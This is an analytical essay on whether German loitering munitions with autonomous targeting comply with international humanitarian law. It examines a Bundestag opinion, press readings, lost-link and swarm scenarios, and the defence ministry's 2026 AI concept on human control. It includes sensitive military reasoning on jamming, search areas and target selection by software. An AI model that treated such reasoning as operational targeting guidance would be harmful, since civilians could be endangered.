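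The remaining question is what "human intervention" means. If it means that a person must confirm every attack, the statement about critical functions does conflict with the rest of the opinion. The law could then hardly leave open which decisions a human must take part in, and a lost connection would always rule out an attack on a newly found target. If it means any human involvement at all, the statement requires almost nothing, because someone always launches the drone, just as someone has to lay a landmine.

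The most plausible reading is somewhere in between. A human has to supply the understanding of the context that the software lacks, but when they should do so can vary. A naval officer who knows from radar and patrol aircraft that there are no civilian ships within 50 kilometres can supply it before launch, and it will probably still be correct when the weapon strikes. In a town, an officer's knowledge of who is in a street may be out of date after a minute, so someone has to look again just before the strike. This reading explains the comparison between the sea and the city and makes all the quoted statements consistent. It is still an interpretation, and the original sentence on critical functions might turn out to be stricter.

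The Research Services write in the summary that compliance with the law must be assured *im Ergebnis*, whether a human or a machine decided on an attack. German lawyers usually mean "ultimately" by this phrase. Its literal translation, "in the result", could suggest that a weapon is lawful as long as it happens to hit the right targets. That would be wrong in law, because an attacker who fires into a town without checking anything violates the duty of precaution even if by luck the shell hits an enemy tank.

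The Research Services' sentence also allows for a machine deciding on an attack. The ICRC rejects describing machines as making such decisions, but both institutions require human users to ensure that the attack complies with the law, so the difference may be mostly one of wording. It could still matter in court, where a commander might prefer to argue that the machine had decided.

The claim that algorithms can't understand context will need regular checking. In 2026 general-purpose AI models can recognise from a photograph that the people beside a tank are medics, which is a kind of contextual understanding. However, a small computer in a diving drone may not be able to run such a model, and a blurred picture limits any software. Recognising medics is also easier than weighing their lives against a military advantage. If the necessary human role depends on the state of technology, better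 software could reduce it without any change in the law. Supporters of autonomous weapons will probably find this sensible, but opponents have reason to worry, because the armies and companies that want to use the software also have most of the data about how well it works.

### Concerns about the drones, or about something else

The press drew opposite conclusions from the opinion on the day it became public. A German financial news site ran *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026), or "Bundestag opinion sees concerns about Bundeswehr kamikaze drones". According to the headline of Monroy's article, which also appeared in the left-wing daily *nd*, German drones could conflict with international law and experts see autonomous functions as "incompatible". Wiegold's article was headlined "Kamikaze drones are not the problem".

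The introduction to the Bundestag opinion uses the word *Bedenken* ("concerns"), as does the financial site's headline, *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen*. But in the introduction, the concerns are about autonomous weapons that make decisions in the specific situation, and the sentence doesn't mention the Bundeswehr or its drones. The article's first sentence is more careful than its headline. It refers to "considerable" questions under international law about a particular way of using the drones with AI. The headline omits this condition and the fact that the document isn't the Bundestag's view.

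Monroy's headline goes further and is harder to defend, because "incompatible" contradicts the Research Services' conclusion, which Monroy correctly reports under the heading "Autonomy not unlawful per se". Adding "at present and without human intervention" would have made the headline match his account of the critical functions. Monroy also writes that, according to the opinion, the German drones fly in a legal grey area because no treaty bans autonomous weapons. The lack of a treaty doesn't create a grey area by itself, because the general law of war still applies, as it does to howitzers, which have no special treaty either. It is unclear how these general rules apply when software selects the target.

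Wiegold correctly points out that the study deals with lethal autonomous weapons as a whole and can't be a targeted assessment of the army's purchase. Its table of contents has no chapter on loitering munitions. The part closest to the reported worry, on weapons without a continuous data link, begins on page 22 of 23 and shares the last two pages with the passage on swarms. The army's drones also fall outside the prevailing definition of lethal autonomous weapons as long as a human confirms their targets.

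Wiegold's conclusion that the munitions seem comparatively unproblematic under the opinion is less secure, because the opinion doesn't examine the drones and so can't show whether they are a problem. He relies partly on Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who thinks the opinion makes clear that loitering munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. Sauer knows the field well and worked for a time as an expert in the UN body that dealt with autonomous weapons. He also hosts a podcast with Wiegold, as Wiegold discloses, so the two aren't fully independent sources. Sauer's argument depends mostly on the condition that soldiers use the drones correctly, which assumes that the software allows correct use in every situation, including when a drone is jammed. The army hasn't published the settings that would show this.

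Gohlke's reading departs furthest from the opinion. According to Monroy, she told *nd* that anyone who buys kamikaze drones that can attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law". But the Research Services wrote in their opinion for her that losing the link doesn't automatically end human control. Her demand that the government test all three manufacturers' systems is easier to support, since under the opinion the lawful degree of autonomy depends on what the particular weapon can do. Nobody outside the army and the companies can currently find that out for the HX-2, the Virtus or the FV-014.

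## When the radio link fails: which attacks would be lawful

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. It works best close to the receiver, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is 40 kilometres from the drone and an enemy jammer is 2 kilometres from it, each watt from the jammer arrives about 400 times as strongly as a watt from the operator. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this disadvantage, but a drone will still tend to lose its link as it nears well-defended tanks.

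The link can also fail without enemy interference. Over flat ground, an operator with a 10-metre mast loses radio line of sight to a drone 60 kilometres away once it drops below about 130 metres. An HX-2 diving at 45 degrees at top speed would hit about three seconds later.

Armies want autonomy largely because links fail. Helsing presented the HX-2 as an answer to jamming, and its co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the company was giving the ability to act "back to operators". But while the link is down, the operator can't act, so the software does. The other military reason is speed. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to wait for data to travel or for a person to react, according to TAB's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a briefing by the Bundestag's technology assessment office. Jamming is the hardest case for the law because autonomy is most useful to an army when nobody can correct the drone's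 mistakes.

Relay drones can keep some links working, and both sides in Ukraine fly small drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which a jammer can't affect. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### The conditions for an attack without a link

A drone that loses its link doesn't have to attack. In the passage that Wiegold quotes, the Research Services write that a partly autonomous weapon usually crashes or destroys itself, depending on its programming. For weapons that carry on, they report these conditions:

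- The weapon must keep to one specific target that someone identified beforehand, and must not work from a "generalised" target profile.
- The area and the period in which it acts alone must be extremely small.
- When the time runs out or the weapon leaves the area, it must reliably switch itself off or return safely to base.
- Its behaviour must stay predictable if a sensor fails, someone interferes with it or conditions are unexpected.
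- People must be able to forecast with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area, and establish before the mission that the attack will probably comply with humanitarian law.

The Research Services pass these on as other people's demands, so a drone that fails one of them isn't automatically unlawful.

"Beforehand" could mean before launch or before the link fails. Metis, a research institute at the Bundeswehr University Munich, defines loitering munitions as weapons that soldiers launch without a specific target (Metis 2022). If "beforehand" meant before launch, few could meet the first condition. It makes more sense to include targets that the operator confirms in flight before the link fails, since the conditions concern what the drone does after it loses contact.

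The first condition is also hard to reconcile with the passage's last sentence. The Research Services report there that autonomous use without constant supervision is conceivable if the attack options "over which the weapon system can decide autonomously" are limited in time and space. A drone that must keep to one tank has hardly any options to decide between, so the last sentence seems to allow a search for any tank in a small area, which the first condition rules out.

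### Thirty seconds and ten minutes

Calibre Defence reported a top speed of 220 km/h for the HX-2. The drone reaches that speed in a dive, so the distance it would cover in ten minutes at 220 km/h is an upper limit, not a realistic flight. The table compares the HX-2 with the Virtus at cruising speed and with people on the ground.

| | Distance in 30 seconds | Distance in 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
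| HX-2 at 220 km/h | 1.8 km | 37 km |
| Virtus at 120 km/h | 1 km | 20 km |
| Car at 50 km/h | 420 m | 8.3 km |
| Person walking at 5 km/h | 42 m | 830 m |

To be sure that no civilian car will be beside the tank when the drone hits, an officer has to know about every car within 420 metres if impact is 30 seconds away. A single camera picture can show most of that area. If impact is ten minutes away, the radius grows to 8.3 kilometres and the area to about 220 square kilometres, 400 times larger. No drone camera covers that much ground, so the officer has to estimate how much traffic there will be. The estimate may be very good in an evacuated area, but it is unreliable near a town. This is a good reason to keep the time before impact extremely short.

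The drone also has to stay inside its area. A Virtus would take ten minutes to cruise from Rūdninkai to the Belarusian border. A virtual fence on the drone's map works only if the drone can determine its position, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation too. Cameras can replace the satellites unless clouds hide the ground. A timer is more reliable because it doesn't depend on navigation. Switching off the drone is still dangerous, because it weighs 12 kilograms and carries a warhead. It should preferably come down away from villages with its fuse disarmed.

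### The link drops during the dive onto a confirmed tank

If an operator confirms a tank in an open field, the drone dives, and the link fails 20 seconds before impact, the attack easily meets the conditions. A person chose the target and weighed the expected harm moments earlier, and the drone has little time to go wrong. A link failure in the last three seconds makes no practical difference, because an abort command would arrive too late anyway.

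The remaining risk is that the drone loses the tank. Tracking software follows a patch of the image from frame to frame, and it can jump to a similar object nearby, for instance if the tank drives behind a barn and a harvester comes out the other side. If a drone loses its target while it has no radio link, it should therefore steer into empty ground and not look for another target.

Helsing's plan to let future drones break off and attack again once smoke has cleared would make this harder. After a minute of smoke, the drone would have to determine by itself whether the tank in view is the one the operator confirmed. That tank may have driven away, and an ambulance or a captured tank may have arrived. The second attack would need its own time limit, probably a very short one.

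### Civilians appear after the link drops

The link fails 30 seconds before impact, and ten seconds later a family's car stops beside the tank. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If the operator's screen is dark, nobody learns that the car is there, so nobody breaches this duty in the remaining 20 seconds.

The lawfulness of the strike then depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected when deciding on it. If the family died in their car on a farm track in an evacuated district at three in the morning, the attack was probably lawful, because an officer would have had little reason to expect a car there. The same deaths on a road beside a bus stop at a quarter to eight would point to a violation, because an officer should have expected somebody to turn up.

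A jammer near the drone may block the operator's commands while the video still gets through, because the operator's receiver is far from the jammer. The operator would see the car and press an abort button that does nothing. The operator would have done everything possible, but the officer who planned the attack may not have. If reconnaissance has found jammers around the tanks, the officer should assume that nobody will be able to stop the dive, and choose the target and time of the attack accordingly.

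Software could also break off an attack without a human command. A crude rule, such as turning away whenever something resembling a civilian car appears within 50 metres of the target, wouldn't require the drone to weigh lives against military advantage. The rule would sometimes stop a lawful attack, and enemy crews might exploit it by parking beside civilian cars, though that would be illegal. Even so, it would probably prevent some deaths, and few opponents of autonomous weapons would object to a drone calling off a strike by itself.

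### The drone searches an area for any tank

In his article on the opinion, Monroy gives the example of a soldier who programs a target into a drone, which circles for hours and then dives onto a tank because the tank's shape, heat, sound or markings match an entry in a database. The German drones probably can't stay up that long, since the Virtus flies for an hour at most, but a 40-minute flight raises the same legal problem.

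This attack fails the first condition because the database entry is a generalised profile. It could still be lawful under the looser concluding sentence, depending mainly on the place and the time limit. In a forest of nine square kilometres that enemy troops have occupied and all civilians have left, a Virtus whose camera covers a strip 730 metres wide could search the whole area once in about six minutes. With a seven-minute limit, it would mostly find what was there when the officer studied the forest. If the limit were an hour, it would pass over the forest nearly ten times and increasingly find vehicles that had arrived since. The officer would then have to predict who will drive into the forest, which is much harder than assessing what is already there.

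Even in a short search, the drone might find a tank whose crew is surrendering, or one that its own side captured that morning, and a map would show neither. An officer could accept this risk only after establishing that both cases are very unlikely, which hardly any officer could do in a town.

A common case falls between attacking a tank the operator has confirmed and attacking any tank the software finds. A reconnaissance drone reports a tank at certain coordinates, the attack drone flies there, and the link fails before the operator has confirmed anything. If the software finds one tank at exactly that spot two minutes later, it is probably the reported one. If it finds a tank 400 metres away after 15 minutes, nobody knows whether it is the same one. A bunker or a bridge can't move, so the first condition is much easier to meet for fixed targets.

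A strike in Ukraine illustrates why tight limits aren't enough. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with experimental AI targeting exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone to that station. In the final stretch its software chose a target by itself, reportedly after being trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building. The wreckage had no antennas for remote control, so there was no radio link that could fail, and this is partly why Ukrainian experts inferred that such drones act autonomously.

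The account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) slightly overstates the drone's autonomy in its title, since people had chosen the petrol station. If the account is right, the software had only a small area and a short time in which to choose, and it may have recognised the right object. The attack did not meet the requirements of predictable flight and, above all, of sound judgement before launch, because anyone could have foreseen that civilians would be at a petrol station in a city.

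### A swarm divides the targets among its members

In a swarm, drones exchange data and software assigns each of them a task. If an operator confirms five tanks as targets and five drones divide them up, a person has still selected every target, and it hardly matters legally which drone hits which tank. If the link to the operator then fails, each drone is in much the same legal position as the single drone diving onto a confirmed tank.

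The drones may fail to divide the tanks among themselves if the jammer also cuts the links between them. If each drone then picked one of the five tanks at random, the chance that every tank got exactly one drone would be about 4 per cent. On average, between one and two drones would attack a tank that another drone was already attacking. A second drone that arrives a minute later may hit a wreck as wounded soldiers climb out, and the law protects them once they can no longer fight. Two warheads may also do more damage to the house next door than the operator accepted from one. The simplest remedy is to assign each drone its tank in advance and bar it from switching targets without a link.

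If the operator has approved only an area, every drone in the swarm searches it for any tank. This multiplies the problems of a single drone's search, because ten drones can choose ten wrong targets before anyone learns of the first mistake, and they probably all tend to make the same errors.

*Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the German federal government's written reply to questions from the far-right AfD, addresses this subject in two sentences. AfD members had asked whether German defences would suffer if future swarms were too large for significant human control. The government replied that no such danger existed and that the Bundeswehr always obeys the law when it uses AI. Asked who is responsible if a software error leads an autonomous system to attack civilians, it said that lawyers could assess this only case by case. This answer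 gives no guidance to an officer planning a swarm attack.

### Shells and homing missiles

Armies have long used shells and missiles that nobody can call back. The American Javelin missile locks onto a tank that the gunner has chosen and then follows its image. A drone that loses its link while diving onto a confirmed tank does roughly the same, so anyone who considers that dive unlawful would have to explain why the Javelin is lawful.

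Some older weapons select their own targets. The Bundeswehr's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that descend by parachute, scan the ground with infrared and radar sensors, and fire at an armoured vehicle if they detect one. If they find none, they self-destruct. Because the submunitions search for a generalised target profile, a strict single-target rule would apparently prohibit a shell that the German army has had for about 25 years. This is probably the best argument for the looser reading of the conditions.

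The comparison fails on scale. A SMArt submunition searches an area roughly 200 metres across for well under a minute. A Virtus with the camera described above could search about 88 square kilometres in an hour, nearly 3,000 times as much ground. An artillery officer can have a fairly good idea of what will be in the smaller area over the next minute, but nobody has a fairly good idea of what will be in the larger one over an hour.

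The comparison with artillery also fails because soldiers may know less at launch. A gunner fires at a place or an object that someone has already judged, whereas soldiers can launch a loitering munition because they haven't found a target yet. If the link fails early, nobody makes the judgement that would normally come later. A shell can't fly back, but an army with loitering munitions usually has alternatives, such as a relay, a timer or a drone that flies home, so a court could ask why it didn't use them.

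Older weapons are also an imperfect standard. In May 1982 two Argentine Exocet missiles hit the British merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor* near the Falkland Islands and killed 12 people. A warship's decoys had apparently diverted the missiles, which then locked onto the next large ship. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was carrying military helicopters and was probably a lawful target, but the missiles would also have hit a hospital ship in the same position.

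### What Gohlke and Sauer disagree about

Gohlke argues that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link knowingly accepts breaches of the law. The reasoning seems to be that software can't yet judge whether a target is legitimate, so a human has to be involved, but jamming will cut that human off, as everyone knows from Ukraine. On this view, a government that still buys such drones can foresee unlawful strikes and accepts them.

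Gohlke's argument is weak where it infers what soldiers will do with a drone from what the drone can do. Soldiers can use a rifle to kill someone who is surrendering, but an army doesn't accept that crime by buying rifles. Article 36 reviews concern a weapon's normal or expected use, so Gohlke's conclusion follows only if the army expects its drones to pick targets without a link in places where that would be unlawful. She could reply that resistance to jamming is a main selling point of these drones, so attacks without a link are part of their expected use. That is a fair point, but such attacks include the lawful dive onto a confirmed tank as well as the unlawful search for targets in a town.

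Sauer concludes from the conditions for lost links that loitering munitions raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. Wiegold, who reports this, describes the difficult case as a drone that loses contact and continues its final approach alone. Sauer is very probably right about that case. His conclusion is less helpful for a drone that loses contact while still searching for a target, unless "correct use" means that the drone must then abort its mission.

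Gohlke and Sauer may be talking about different moments in the same flight. Gohlke's objection is most persuasive before the operator has confirmed a target, and Sauer's reply is most persuasive afterwards. Whether they disagree about the German drones depends on facts that the army hasn't published.

It is unclear whether the drones can attack an unconfirmed target without a radio link. An article on the engineering site GlobalSpec reports that the HX-2 can search for, "re-identify" and strike targets without a continuous connection. "Re-identify" could mean that the drone looks again for a tank somebody has already found, which is much easier to defend as lawful than a search for any tank. But a copywriter may have chosen the word without intending that distinction.

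Another question is who can switch such a mode on. If the German version lacks it, or only the manufacturer can unlock it, Gohlke's premise largely no longer applies to these drones. If an operator can select it from a menu, meeting Sauer's condition of correct use depends on the discipline of soldiers who are under fire and about to lose an expensive drone.

It also matters when links fail. A Virtus that flies 40 kilometres and searches for ten minutes is in the air for about half an hour, and the dive takes up less than 2 per cent of that. Failures probably cluster near the end of the flight, because jammers protect the targets and the drone drops below the radio horizon. That would support Sauer. If failures were spread evenly over the flight, nearly all would come before confirmation, which would support Gohlke. The army could measure this fairly easily by jamming its own drones at different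 stages of flight, with plaster instead of warheads, and recording what each one does.

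## The German government's policy on human control

German governments have promised for more than a decade that people will stay in control of weapons, but for most of that time they did not define control. The defence ministry tried to define it in an AI concept that took effect on 9 April 2026 and was published in August. Under the concept, people can have control over an attack even if nobody confirms the individual target.

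### Earlier promises

In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the SPD wanted to outlaw fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from humans. In 2018 the same parties rejected autonomous weapons "beyond human control". In 2021 the SPD, the Greens and the FDP narrowed this rejection to *lethal* autonomous weapons that are *completely* beyond human control.

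The added words matter for a drone that an officer sends into a forest for seven minutes to attack any tank it finds. No human chooses the individual tank, so the 2013 wording arguably covers this drone. But the drone is hardly "completely" beyond human control, since the officer chose the forest and the time limit. The negotiators may not have had such cases in mind.

In 2020 the government told the Left Party's parliamentary group that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for an operation "as such", including its limits and conditions, and that the decision to use lethal force must remain with humans. This reply is not entirely clear, because an officer who approves the seven-minute search has also decided on an operation and its limits. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), an investigation for the non-profit newsroom Correctiv, treats the reply as fairly clear.

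At the UN, Germany joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand in a paper calling for human control over the selection and attack of targets. The states wanted developers to prepare for this control while designing a weapon. The Berlin foreign policy institute SWP wrote in 2021 that Germany still needed to work out how to put human control into practice. Frank Sauer wrote, in a volume from the CDU-affiliated Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, that Germany had no official position comparable to those of its partners.

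In February 2025 Germany supported the Paris Declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons, a political commitment without legal force. The declaration's English phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" became the ministry's criterion of context-dependent human control.

### The AI concept

Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* (2025) reported in November 2025 that the defence ministry (BMVg) would present its long-awaited concept at the end of the year and clarify how far autonomous weapons may operate without human control. The document, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), came several months late. It covers every use of AI in the ministry and the armed forces, from personnel management to weapons. The head of the ministry's innovation and cyber department approved it as an internal regulation, without a vote in parliament. The ministry based the public version largely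 on a classified one, so there may be further rules that outsiders don't know.

The most important point in the German government's policy is that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". Interaction means a person does something during the attack, such as confirming a target, while control also includes what people decide beforehand. Similarly, someone who sets an oven timer controls when the oven switches off, even if they are in the garden when it does.

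The ministry adds that human interaction in selecting and attacking targets takes place "whenever possible", but that not every use of a weapon requires it. The necessary amount depends on the situation. Urban areas may require more than combat in the air or at sea, which the ministry describes as far from civilians and civilian infrastructure.

"Whenever possible" could be read strictly or very loosely. Under a strict reading, an army that can confirm targets by radio must do so, even if that takes longer. But once an enemy jams the radio, confirmation is no longer possible, so the rule seems not to apply in the situation that worries critics most. The ministry doesn't say in the concept whether a drone must then abort its attack.

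Monroy quotes a nearly identical comparison of sea and city from the Research Services' opinion. That opinion has a chapter on the ministry's guidelines, so the comparison probably comes from the ministry and is therefore weak evidence that the Research Services reached the same view independently.

#### The ministry's conditions

The concept also contains a list of conditions, which Germany shares with France, for context-appropriate control of weapons with autonomous functions. The list overlaps with the five criteria in the Research Services' opinion, but not completely:

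| Research Services' criterion | Closest conditions in the ministry's list |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding of the system | People have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it |
| Predictability | Tests and certification ensure that the weapon is reliable and predictable; people set the mission's goal, target types, duration and area |
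| Monitoring and an opportunity to intervene | People can assess and observe how reliable the weapon is |
| Effective intervention | None |
| Attribution of responsibility | People answer for the decision to use the weapon and for violations of the law; it stays within a human chain of command |

The ministry probably left the ability to abort an attack off its list of conditions deliberately, since aborting is a form of human interaction and the ministry says control doesn't always require any. But it introduces the list with "among other things", so it may require an abort function elsewhere.

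The ministry's list only requires people to define a target type, such as tanks. The strictest condition that the Research Services cite for when a drone loses its link is that it must keep to one specific target, which someone identified beforehand. The seven-minute search of the forest could meet all of the ministry's conditions and still fail this stricter condition.

#### A definition that covers almost nothing

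The ministry complains in the concept that people often wrongly equate AI in the Bundeswehr with lethal autonomous weapon systems. A footnote gives the ministry's own definition of these systems, which it agreed with the foreign office. Such a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force only against persons. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all "without any human influence and control".

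It is hard to think of a weapon that meets this definition. An HX-2 that searched for tanks with its radio off would be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. It would not be one under the ministry's, because it would target vehicles, a human would have launched it, and it would presumably learn nothing during its only attack. Even a drone that targeted individual soldiers would not meet the ministry's definition if an officer had set its search area. The government could therefore truthfully promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons and still use either drone.

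The footnote does limited harm because the ministry's conditions apply to all weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they meet the definition. It mainly harms public debate, because when a minister rejects "lethal autonomous weapons", most listeners will think of many more weapons than the ministry means.

#### Testing and updates

The rules on testing are more precise than those on human control. Soldiers must be able to check whether the software's suggestions are plausible, and in critical areas they must keep practising without AI in case it fails. After developers retrain a model, qualified staff who were not directly involved in its development must validate it again. For high-risk systems, the ministry requires "zero-failure" tests, which the software apparently must pass without a single mistake. Sensible tests for an attack drone might include ambulances and burnt-out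 tanks.

The zero-failure rule covers AI that the Bundeswehr develops or develops further, so it may not apply to software that Helsing or Stark wrote. For AI from outside companies, the ministry asks for proof that the AI meets NATO's principles of responsible use, which are much more general than the zero-failure rule.

These rules will matter more as updates become frequent. The Bundeswehr wants open software architectures in all future arms orders so that it can add AI to weapons faster, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026). The concept also provides for updates during a mission, once the new version has passed validation. The legal review of weapons under Article 36 is separate from this validation, and a review that takes months would be hard to combine with updates that take days.

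The ministry's passage on documentation calls for the records of every decision to name a responsible person "or system component". For a weapon, this contradicts the ministry's own condition that humans bear the responsibility, because a system component cannot be put on trial, though the wording may be harmless for office software.

### What the ministry told Correctiv

Correctiv reported on 23 September 2026 that a human no longer has to take part in every step of a German attack. Eckert relied on the AI concept, the 2020 reply to the Left Party, German statements at the UN talks in Geneva, and written answers from the ministry.

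A ministry spokeswoman confirmed that weapons may act by themselves in some circumstances. She wrote that the decision to use military force remains with humans, but that how far a weapon's partly autonomous functions can be used depends on the individual case. She gave two examples. In the first, a ship's defences fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves once a human has released them. In the second, "suppressive fire against enemy positions" to rescue isolated soldiers could take place without further human interaction.

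Correctiv also asked which decisions a human must make in the "kill chain", the sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and attacking a target and then assessing the result. The spokeswoman said she couldn't make a general statement about what human control means in practice. This is the weakest part of the ministry's answer, because a policy can allow for unusual cases and still set a default, such as that a human selects the target unless the weapon is defending against missiles.

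Eckert concludes that weapons can act independently as long as a human is involved somewhere in the chain. This is slightly unfair to the ministry, whose conditions also require people to limit the area, the duration and the types of target. An officer who pressed "start" without setting any limits would violate the concept. Eckert's main finding is still correct, and the ministry didn't dispute it.

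### A ship, a battlefield and a city

**Missiles at sea.** The case for automatic defence is strongest on a ship. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from a radar 20 metres above the water until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. A supersonic missile flying at 700 metres a second takes about 40 seconds, so if eight arrive together, an officer who approves each shot has five seconds per missile. Under the concept, the officer can instead switch on the defences when an attack is likely and let them choose which missile to shoot first. Missiles carry no crew, so the main danger is that the software mistakes something else for a missile.

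In peacetime around 2,000 ships are on the Baltic at any moment and airliners cross it all day, although the ministry treats the sea as a place without civilians. Human approval doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an airliner with 290 people on board for an attacking Iranian fighter and shot it down on the captain's orders. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

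The spokeswoman's example also included attack boats. Unlike missiles, boats usually have crews, who can surrender, and a small attack boat may look much like a fishing boat. Boats are also far slower. At 40 knots, a boat needs about eight minutes to cover 10 kilometres, so an officer would normally have time to look at it and decide whether to fire. Speed is therefore a much weaker reason for automatic fire at boats than at missiles, although the ministry mentions them together.

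The concept gives no example from open country, where the army would mostly use its new drones. By the ministry's logic, the necessary human interaction should depend on how many civilians are nearby. In an evacuated forest, the seven-minute search for any tank would probably be permissible if nobody could confirm the target by radio. Farmland is also open battlefield, but the same search would be much harder to justify there if people were still working.

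The example of suppressive fire could describe two very different weapons. Suppressive fire keeps enemy soldiers under cover so that they can't shoot, and it often doesn't have to hit anyone. If a soldier points a remote-controlled machine gun at a trench and the gun keeps firing there, a human has chosen the target, and the case is fairly ordinary. If software detects where shots are coming from and turns the gun on each new position, the software is selecting people as targets, which the ICRC wants to ban. A soldier who climbed out of the trench with his hands up would be safe only if the software recognised the gesture or someone was watching.

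The spokeswoman's wording, as Eckert reports it, could describe either weapon. Rescuing isolated soldiers is a sympathetic example, but the legal duties towards the people in the trench are the same as in any other attack.

The ministry expects more human interaction in cities but doesn't say that a person must confirm every target there. Humanitarian law will often make confirmation necessary anyway, because an officer's knowledge of who is in a street goes out of date quickly. A rule in the concept would still help, since a soldier under fire can apply "no confirmation, no attack" much more easily than a test with several factors.

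Buildings also block radio signals, so links fail easily in streets even without jamming. Cities are therefore among the hardest places technically to maintain interaction, although the ministry wants the most interaction there. If "whenever possible" were the only rule, the army could have less human involvement in a city than in a field. The ministry surely doesn't intend this, but the public text doesn't rule it out.

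### Did the policy change?

For defence against missiles, the ministry mostly wrote down existing practice. Koch and Schörnig pointed out in 2017 that systems protecting ships and camps could already engage incoming missiles or shells by themselves if their users switched them to a fully automatic mode. The army also already had artillery shells that search for a vehicle on their own. German soldiers never had to take part in every step of every attack, so Correctiv exaggerates the change when it writes "no longer". The criterion of context-appropriate control also predates the concept by more than a year, as it dates from the Paris Declaration.

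The official wording has barely changed. In 2020 the government wrote that the decision to use lethal force must remain with humans, and in 2026 the spokeswoman wrote almost the same about military force. But the ministry now states openly how far from the strike that decision may be.

The ministry's position is still new in at least one respect. By naming suppressive fire and attack boats, the ministry extended the permission to targets with people in them. Earlier governments could tolerate automatic missile defence as a technical exception while the public assumed that a person would decide on any attack that kills people. The 2020 reply didn't clearly forbid the extension, but hardly any reader would have expected it to be allowed. The government therefore broke no precise rule, but it chose the more permissive of two readings that its predecessors had left open, which is new for offensive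 weapons.

The concept may also make later changes easier. The ministry writes that its ethical assessment has to take account of "changes in normative preferences" in times of crisis and conflict. It adds that it may need to adapt its ethical principles to keep up with technology and to face an enemy who doesn't share German values. Any such change would, it says, have to comply with international law, but under pressure the army could still give up a voluntary restriction, such as always having a soldier confirm a target.

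### Slow approval and a faster enemy

The military argument for the concept is that an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The ministry expects that German soldiers could face opponents who let autonomous systems decide when to attack, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier. It wants planners to consider the risks of not using AI as well, including defeat. It also notes that humans sometimes react more slowly and make more mistakes than AI systems.

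The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the Christian Democrats' foundation, makes the same case more bluntly. It says that "in war, there is no second winner" and that, while responsibility must stay with humans, only AI can repel attacks supported by AI.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of an attack is spent waiting for approval. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, it uses up half the time available to respond to a supersonic missile that arrives in 40 seconds. But a Virtus takes 20 minutes to fly 40 kilometres, so the same check lengthens its attack by less than 2 per cent. An enemy who skipped the check would gain almost nothing and would hit more of the wrong vehicles.

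Speed becomes a better argument for autonomy when there are many attack drones. If one operator has to check 30 targets, it takes ten minutes to reach the last one, and by then the tank may have moved. The army can train more operators, which requires money and people that are in limited supply, or let each operator check less. Jamming is an even stronger argument because it makes approval impossible. For the drones in Lithuania, the serious military case for autonomy therefore rests mainly on lost links and a shortage of operators, and only to a small extent on how slowly humans decide.

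An attacker's legal duties stay the same even if the enemy has no scruples. The attacker must still take precautions to protect civilians, who aren't responsible for what their army does. The ministry accepts this, since it calls international law the basis for developing and using AI.

### What international law and the constitution require

Christian Marxsen, a professor of law at Humboldt University in Berlin, notes that the Bundeswehr plans to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. States have not banned fully autonomous weapons or agreed on a convention that regulates AI in weapons, so Germany has no special treaty to apply. The debate is instead dominated by the concept of "relevant human control", which is still not precisely defined. Marxsen concludes that Germany should press hard for international rules.

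Someone could accept Marxsen's premises and still reject the conclusion. If, as the government holds, armed unmanned systems must meet the same legal requirements as other weapons, the general rules may be enough. Marxsen's conclusion is more convincing if those rules leave too much to each army's interpretation. The German concept is decent evidence that they do, because a ministry that takes the law seriously chose the phrase "whenever possible", which a less careful government could use to justify almost anything.

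Marxsen's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, written for an earlier hearing on arming remotely piloted drones, found no general ban on buying or using armed drones and no general duty to have them. He limited this conclusion to drones that humans steer and expressly excluded automatic weapons, so supporters of the new drones can't simply extend it to a drone that selects its own target.

Under Article 25 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the general rules of international law are part of German law and take precedence over ordinary statutes, so no ministry concept can permit an attack that these rules forbid. The EU's AI Act adds little, because it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military purposes.

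#### Human dignity

Article 1 of the Basic Law requires the state to respect and protect human dignity. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges found that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. Opponents of autonomous weapons similarly argue that if software kills a soldier because his outline matches a pattern, nobody has recognised him as a human being before he dies. In his chapter for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Sauer describes this objection as going beyond the protection of civilians, but he exempts self-defence.

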